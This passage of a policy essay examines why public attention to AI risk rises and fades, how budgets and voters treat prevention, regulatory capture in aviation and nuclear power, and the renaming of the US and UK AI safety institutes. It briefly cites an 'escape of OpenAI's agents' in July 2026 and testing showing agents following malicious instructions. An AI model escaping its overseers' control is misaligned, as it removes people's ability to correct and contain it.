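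Budgets behave similarly. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) examined spending in several Western democracies and found that most yearly changes were small and a few were very large. A safety body founded during a burst of attention might therefore keep roughly its first budget for years, which is better than the decline Downs described would suggest. But with only small yearly increases, it would fall further behind a technology that changes within months.

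### Why voters do not pay for prevention

When prevention works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computer systems that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They had some grounds, because countries that had spent much less also had few failures. Nobody could settle the argument, since nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

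In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how this affects politicians' incentives. For American counties, they combined records of storm, flood and earthquake damage, federal spending, and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost a crop, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result.

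Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.8 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that 1 per cent more relief nationwide, or about $122 million over an election cycle, would win the party some 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Budgets reflected this, with the federal government spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The preparedness figures exclude a large new grant for fire departments, most of it related to terrorism. Funding had shifted towards terrorism after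 the attacks of September 2001.

Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that extra 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, saved about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working beyond one cycle, and after allowing for wear and interest, they estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in total.

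The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figure, because the estimate's uncertainty range runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar in a single cycle. The figure is also an average, and the next project might be worth less than the ones the government had already chosen.

Voters did not reward prevention projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term. They should have done so if the only problem was that they failed to notice prevention, or that its benefits came too late for the president who paid for it. They also did not reward relief spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris, which anybody could see. Only money paid directly to individuals won votes. Making prevention more visible might therefore help less than its supporters hope. A public body that tests AI models protects everyone a little but pays nobody directly, so it falls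 into the category of spending that voters rewarded least.

### Pandemic money before and after COVID-19

People who work on epidemics describe their funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. In the United States, the modern cycle began when somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in autumn 2001. Trust for America's Health, a non-profit that tracks these budgets, puts the main federal grant for emergency preparedness in state and local health departments at $940 million in fiscal year 2002 and $675 million in 2020, a loss of about half its value after inflation. Funding for a companion programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in the early 2000s to about $276 million.

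Each new outbreak brought emergency money instead of a larger regular budget. Congress provided about $6 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, more than $7 billion during the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 and about $5 billion for Ebola in 2014. In 2016 it took about seven months to agree on $1.1 billion for Zika. After each emergency, the government let its preparations decline again. The national stockpile gave out tens of millions of N95 masks in 2009 and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it held about 12 million, while health officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The White House created a team for global health threats after the Ebola epidemic, then merged it into another office in 2018.

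After COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, the danger of a pandemic was no longer speculative. The Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years in its 2021 plan, and asked for about $88 billion over five years in 2022. Congress enacted neither plan. The state and local grant rose to $735 million in 2024, but prices had risen by about 21 per cent since 2020, so its purchasing power was roughly a tenth lower than before the pandemic. In its 2026 budget proposal, the Trump administration asked Congress to end both this grant and the hospital programme, which Congress had kept going until then.

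International funding also fell short. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international money. The World Bank's fund for this purpose raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

Weariness explains part of this. *A topic among others*, a study of Finnish journalists during the pandemic, describes how reporters run out of angles and sources, audiences lose interest, and editors become harder to persuade. In America, many people also came to associate pandemic policy with closed schools and mandates they resented, so the pandemic created opponents of preparedness as well as supporters.

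Downs's claim about what survives holds up fairly well. Even after 20 years of erosion, the state grant was far above federal spending on the same purpose before 2001. But survival in law may mean little. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, partly to prevent a repeat of 2018, and by the middle of 2025 it had almost no staff.

### Attention to AI risk since 2023

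The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed how newspapers wrote about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the release and found that the share using at least one of a set of expressions for danger, deception, crime and similar topics rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. After an adviser to the British prime minister warned that AI might be able to kill many people within two years, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI, and found more than 2,000. According to a count reported by The Conversation, 2023 was the first year in which more newspaper articles about the apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear weapons.

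Later attention is harder to measure, because these researchers counted different words in different collections and nobody has continued the counts to the present. Commentators' impressions vary. In October 2025 the Fox News journalist Howard Kurtz asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI" (Kurtz, *Apocalypse Now?*, 2025). Five months later the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said people had moved on and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties (*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

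Attention to AI risk returned abruptly in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts that a senior safety researcher then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Within a week, American public radio carried Brumfiel's report on a surge of fear, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026). This looks more like the bursts of attention Baumgartner and Jones describe than a single rise and decline. Earlier research reviewed in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) likewise found that coverage of generative AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

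Governments' attention is easier to trace, through the names and agendas of their international summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, though 16 companies made safety commitments there. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit under the themes of people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven working-group topics.

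Organizers dropped "safety" from the summit's title after the first meeting, partly because many of the countries that joined later cared more about getting access to AI than about frontier models, which none of them built. Some of the safety work continued elsewhere, for example in the International AI Safety Report, which the first summit commissioned. But by 2025 the heads of government who had discussed catastrophe in 2023 were spending most of their time on other subjects, and in between no catastrophe had happened and no one had found a solution.

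### What the polls show

Public concern about AI rose with the arrival of ChatGPT and stayed high for three years, while the summits turned to other matters. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gathered five surveys of randomly chosen Americans, including one that the Pew Research Center has repeated for years. In 2021, people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, with 52 per cent more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. The share who were more concerned had already reached 52 per cent in August 2023, and it was 50 per cent in June 2025. Pew has shortened the introduction to the question since 2021 but kept the answers the same, and treats the results as one trend.

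The alarm of September 2026 had less effect on public opinion than the headlines might suggest. Quinnipiac University found that 55 per cent of Americans in March, and 53 per cent in September, expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The difference is too small to mean anything. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which draws on a poll of 18 to 21 September, instead reports rising concern. The two findings may be compatible, because a frightening prediction about the future of humanity need not change someone's mind about AI in daily life. YouGov also draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys, a method Roser considered too unreliable to include.

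Other striking poll results from that autumn have no comparable earlier figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A year earlier, according to SmarterArticles, 53 per cent had told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. These figures do not show a 20-point rise, since many people are concerned about things they consider unlikely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

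### Concern and priority

None of those questions made people choose between AI and their other concerns, so someone can be very concerned about AI and still vote based on food prices. Peters and Hogwood used a better measure of priority, Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, in which naming one problem leaves less room for others.

Ansolabehere and Konisky, who surveyed Americans about climate change for a decade, found that large majorities expressed concern but that the concern was not very deep. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, reported that only 4, 10 and 5 per cent of voters called the environment their most important issue in the presidential elections of 1984, 1988 and 1992. Yet by 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency had existed for more than 20 years. An institution can last a long time on widespread but shallow support if it is backed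 by law and nobody with enough power is determined to abolish it, but that support is less useful when somebody tries.

A few of the AI questions do include a trade-off. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But slower development is a small sacrifice for people who do not work in the industry, and pollsters did not ask whether they would give up a chatbot or pay more tax. AP-NORC found little sign that either party would gain by taking up the cause. About a fifth of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, about a fifth trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

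### Does AI fit the cycle?

AI meets two of Downs's conditions reasonably well. Only a minority has suffered serious harm from it so far, and a very large number of people benefit. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. His third condition does not hold yet, because AI is still exciting, an advantage that nuclear waste and flood defences never had. New models appear every few weeks, and incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 make vivid stories.

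Job losses may do even more to keep AI in the news. If AI puts people out of work in every region and profession, the harm will reach well beyond the minority that Downs had in mind, and those affected will not need news coverage to remind them of it. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers should be a priority in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

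Attention to AI in general, however, may do little for the people who watch for catastrophes. A legislature could discuss AI every week because of lost jobs, pupils' homework and data centres' electricity use, and still cut the budget for testing frontier models. Even among the dangers to humanity, the public worries more about misuse. Asked to choose, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

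Frequent incidents could also wear people out. If each one brings talk of extinction and then passes without great harm, the public may come to discount the danger, as NASA did when its shuttles kept returning safely. Some of the reactions that Downs expected in his fourth stage appeared within weeks of Coxon's resignation. SmarterArticles describes readers who took in the warning and then, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) reports that the White House and critics of the industry questioned the motives behind the warnings. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. This suspicion is hard to dispel because anyone who knows enough about frontier models to give a credible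 warning has probably worked for a company that sells them.

AI has not yet had a long quiet period, which would be a different test. Concern in the Pew surveys has stayed level for three years, but new products and incidents kept arriving during that time. Pandemic funding fell between outbreaks even though most people would still have agreed that a pandemic was possible, which suggests that AI funding would also fall even if concern did not. The surge of attention in 2023 led to AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and both still exist under other names. In a quiet decade, their budgets would depend mainly on officials and legislators who deal with AI every year, and those officials would meet most often with the companies that build it.

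## When do overseers come to serve the firms they oversee?

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways, while the courts had left it almost no real power. He also expected its members, with time, to "take the business and railroad view of things".

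Olney was describing regulatory capture, and scholars have often quoted his letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Capture is easier to suspect than to demonstrate, and researchers disagree about how it happens.

### How capture is supposed to happen

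The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the best-known early account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory commissions pass through four periods. In gestation, public anger over some abuse slowly produces a law. In youth, the commissioners are eager to use their powers but lack experience. The industry has better lawyers, and the reformers who fought for the law lose interest. In maturity, the commissioners have few allies outside the industry, so they avoid conflict, follow precedent and start to act as the industry's managers. By old age, they mostly protect the firms they know, until a scandal sets off new demands for reform.

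If Bernstein was right, agencies should get worse as they age. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their entire lives and found that they did not become more captured or more rigid, and did not necessarily lose political support. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, agreed with Bernstein that an agency turns towards the industry when the public movement behind it fades, but argued that it can turn back if voters start to care again. His theory fitted agency budgets better than its rivals did in four of the five areas of regulation he checked. None of the theories fitted the Food and Drug Administration. Weingast called his results tentative, but if they hold, whether an agency serves the industry depends more on public attention than on the agency's age.

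The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulators can serve an industry from the start, without decaying first, because the industry usually wanted the regulation. He thought firms seek rules that keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for instance, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

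Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, about $24 a person. Few people will organise a campaign over $24, but the quotas were worth a great deal to each oil company. ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups can act together more easily than large ones. Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note that he never used the phrase in it. On his account, a regulator serves the industry from the start and continues to do so as long as the industry is better organised than the public.

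Officials may also depend on an industry for information. If they cannot check a company's figures, they can act in good faith and still reach the conclusion the company wanted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially exposed to this problem because the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more than the officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who realise how little they know turn to experts, who tend to work for the companies with the most at stake. This dependence is likely to grow whenever the technology advances faster than an agency's staff can learn.

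James Kwak, a law professor, sought to explain why American bank regulators shared so many of the bankers' beliefs before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he proposed that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. This can happen without a bribe or even the hope of a job. In one experiment he cites, players labelled "stars" by researchers after a trivia quiz received better offers of money from other players, although the label was effectively random.

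Kwak's evidence from banking is more anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook an official from an older bank regulator for one of the bureau's staff. "No, I'm one of you," the official told him. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that such feelings decided a policy, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes. If he is right, the risk grows with contact and with the industry's prestige, and few industries have had more prestige than AI has now.

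### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss complain that people see capture behind almost every regulatory failure. They compare this to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two arguing a few days earlier. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but it does not show that he did it.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things. First, the accuser must say what the public interest was, specifically enough that someone else could show the account is wrong. Second, the accuser must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, the accuser must give evidence that the industry deliberately sought this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or that it gained is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that their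 standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests deriving it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works for aviation, where the law requires the regulator to put safety first, but less well for frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has passed little law against which to judge an official's conduct.

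Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Critics often assume capture is strong and call for abolition, which would make matters worse if it is weak. A firm can also capture a regulator to get fewer rules or looser enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. For a body that guards against disasters, this is more worrying than the form that concerned Stigler, in which firms use rules to shut out rivals.

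### Boeing and the FAA

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work, because it could never hire enough engineers to inspect every part of every design. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, paid and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met safety rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

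A House of Representatives committee reported on the consequences in September 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. When Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

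Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements.

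By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the MAX is a less clear case of capture than its reputation suggests. The public interest was plain, and the FAA gave more and more of its work to a company with a stake in the result. But Congress had authorised the delegation. Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for more of it and got it, but the president signed that law a year and a half after the FAA had certified the MAX, 24 days before the first crash. Boeing's deception of FAA officials also complicates the charge, because the company would have had less reason to mislead officials who were already willing to do what it wanted.

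The case is much better evidence of dependence. Barkett and colleagues argue that trust built over decades of mostly successful collaboration had replaced independent checking, and they note that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. The agency was also slow to act when it had better information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

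### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulators had the crucial information for years before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people. In July 2012 it reported that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had been captured.

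The commission found that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency did not order TEPCO to protect the plant. In 2006 it had told operators to recheck their reactors against new earthquake guidelines, but TEPCO quietly postponed its final response from 2009 to 2016.

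The regulators' habits dated back to at least the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided they did not need to, then asked the operators to write the justification.

This case comes closer than the Boeing case to meeting the standard, because the commission documented what the industry did and why. New rules might have forced the operators to shut down reactors for improvements, and would have helped opponents suing the operators. The utilities' trade federation therefore argued against the rules and drew out the negotiations, using its members' better knowledge of the plants. The regulators' staff rotated between posts every few years, which left them poorly placed to argue back.

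The Japanese government shared responsibility with the industry. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which the government wanted for its own reasons, chiefly to import less fuel. Officials who had told the public for decades that the plants were safe also found it hard to order expensive improvements, because doing so would have implied that they had been wrong. Kurokawa's preface to the English edition blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". Critics thought this explanation let particular people off too lightly. The FAA also made some of the same mistakes in a very different culture, which weakens his explanation.

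### What experts have said about AI

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about the industry's influence in the United States. The experts, four of them in Europe, came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

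Agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems and solutions officials think about, came up in 15 of the interviews. Firms can do this by telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, for example, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that becomes the starting point for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. The status of AI executives and engineers came up in 7, as Kwak would have expected. One interviewee thought elected officials might copy an executive's views to be near "the cool tech CEO".

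Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, but they worried that it might. They mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, although that had been the main subject of public argument about AI and capture. One doubted that a licence would keep out many rivals when training a model might cost a billion dollars.

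The study is a good guide to what worried informed outsiders, but it cannot show how much industry influence achieved. The table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers, and there was little AI regulation to capture in early 2024. The experts also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals for regulation. This makes Carpenter and Moss's test difficult to apply, because its first step is to define the public interest.

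In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs, and the count has other limitations. Their 27 mechanisms include breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a product can do and complaining about unfair rules, all of which a company can do without changing a regulator's mind. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no answers in common on 35. The results also depended on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those the researchers had first collected because of their interest in capture, but in only 3 per cent of those they found through a systematic search.

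### Money and jobs

The industry's political spending has grown quickly. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. These are small amounts for companies of their size. Meta spent several times as much, though it has many other interests in Washington.

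Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light national rules and opposes some who have sponsored state AI laws. Meta set up its own groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

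Public spending of this kind is strong evidence of intent and action, because the donors say what they want. It doesn't show that they get it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though several leading technology companies and investors had supported the moratorium. Campaign money may have its main effect before any vote, by making legislators reluctant to propose a law at all, and that would leave little evidence.

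People move in both directions between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for them. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, moved the other way, having worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of such movement in their articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The French case was Cédric O, a former digital minister who became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and an adviser to it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled him lobbying for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral.

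Moves from government to companies are riskier than moves the other way, because officials who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to annoy it while they are still in office. People who leave a company for a government institute bring knowledge the institute needs, and usually accept lower pay. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Other interviewees expected more people to move between government and industry once there were rules to interpret.

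### Testing by invitation

Britain's AISI does not depend on AI companies for most of its money. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (2026) reports that the British government announced another £120 million for it in October.

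AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The arrangement worked well, but Anthropic had chosen to allow it. AISI would be much less useful without such access, so its managers have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. They might soften a report or drop an awkward test without being asked. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

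Some company support comes closer to funding. Granted AI, a service for people seeking research grants, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme. Governments and public funders also support the project, and the money goes to outside researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in model credits for an AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government is planning. The lab is separate from AISI, so the credits do not pay for AISI's tests of the companies' models. The credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can spend them only on the donors' models, and supplying them probably costs the companies much less than their face value. But a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models would find it expensive to switch. Its scientists might one day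 have to say whether those models help people make biological weapons, and the source of the credits would then matter even if the scientists were perfectly honest.

None of this amounts to capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown a shift in what the institutes test or publish. But like the FAA before the MAX crashes, the institutes need the companies' cooperation to do their work. The AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had in one respect, because they write their own safety frameworks, while Boeing's employees applied the FAA's rules.

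### The case for staying close

Keeping overseers away from the industry would create a different danger, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. An institute that refused to hire from them or talk to their engineers would probably run poor tests. Wei and colleagues treat industry participation as inevitable and often desirable for this reason. Japan's regulators might have resisted the utilities better if more of them had understood reactors as well as the operators did.

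Companies also sometimes ask for stronger oversight. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave several possible reasons for such support. Some people in the industry may sincerely want to protect the public, a company may gain politically when its rivals look irresponsible, and a firm may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Wei and colleagues also report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less keen in private. But a rule that is good for the public is not a case of capture just because a company also wanted it.

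*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. The regulator could end up serving those groups at the public's expense. This is a fair objection to applying Stigler's version of capture to AI, but it has less force against corrosive capture, in which companies seek weaker rules and don't need a protected market.

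Governments can also weaken oversight for their own reasons. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on them. Much of the industry welcomed the order, but the administration had argued from its first weeks that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Birhane and colleagues list similar moves in Europe, where Britain delayed its AI bill and German officials discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

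Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it in repeated elections than when a regulator starts it alone. American voters have not clearly endorsed weaker AI oversight, and most tell pollsters they want more. But a president who believes the country is in a race with China could weaken oversight without being lobbied, because the American institute is part of the government he runs. Stricter rules on lobbying and on jobs in the industry would do little to protect an institute from the politicians in charge of it.

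## What changed when the AI safety institutes were renamed?

Politicians have renamed Britain's AI safety institute once and the American one twice, and none of the new names contains the word "safety". The new names alone don't show that either government stopped caring about the danger, because an office can be renamed without changing its work, or do very little for decades under the same name. Six measures give a better picture of each institute before and after the change: its mandate (what it is supposed to study), budget, staff and leadership, access to models, publications, and independence, meaning its freedom to report a conclusion that ministers or companies dislike.

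### The American institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and Congress let the institute spend up to $10 million that year. The administration asked for several times as much for 2025 but did not get it.

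In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their main new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested one model from each company jointly with the British institute and published the results. In November 2024 it also set up a taskforce through which the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health could help test models for dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

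President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Kelly left the following month. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A press release listed on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

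Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. The word "demonstrable" could narrow the centre's work a good deal, because nobody can demonstrate a danger that has not yet appeared. An official who took it literally would have little reason to ask whether a future model might escape control. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which gives it a stake in the industry's success, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in nuclear power.

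Testing continued after the renaming. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, which the company then fixed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to reviews before release.

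CAISI gained access to more companies' models under its new name. The DeepSeek report is weaker evidence of its independence, because its finding that Chinese models were less secure suited the administration that published it.

### Short-lived directors and a bill in Congress

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November it still had not done so, and Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was also acting as CAISI's director.

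Some of this turnover may be bad luck, but it still does damage. Few experts will leave a good job at an AI company for an office whose next head may change its priorities. A temporary head who also runs a much larger organisation is badly placed to start a research programme that takes years.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same ceiling as in 2024, although its task had grown as companies released far more capable models. Studies of public budgets would predict this pattern for a small agency in an ordinary year.

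On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

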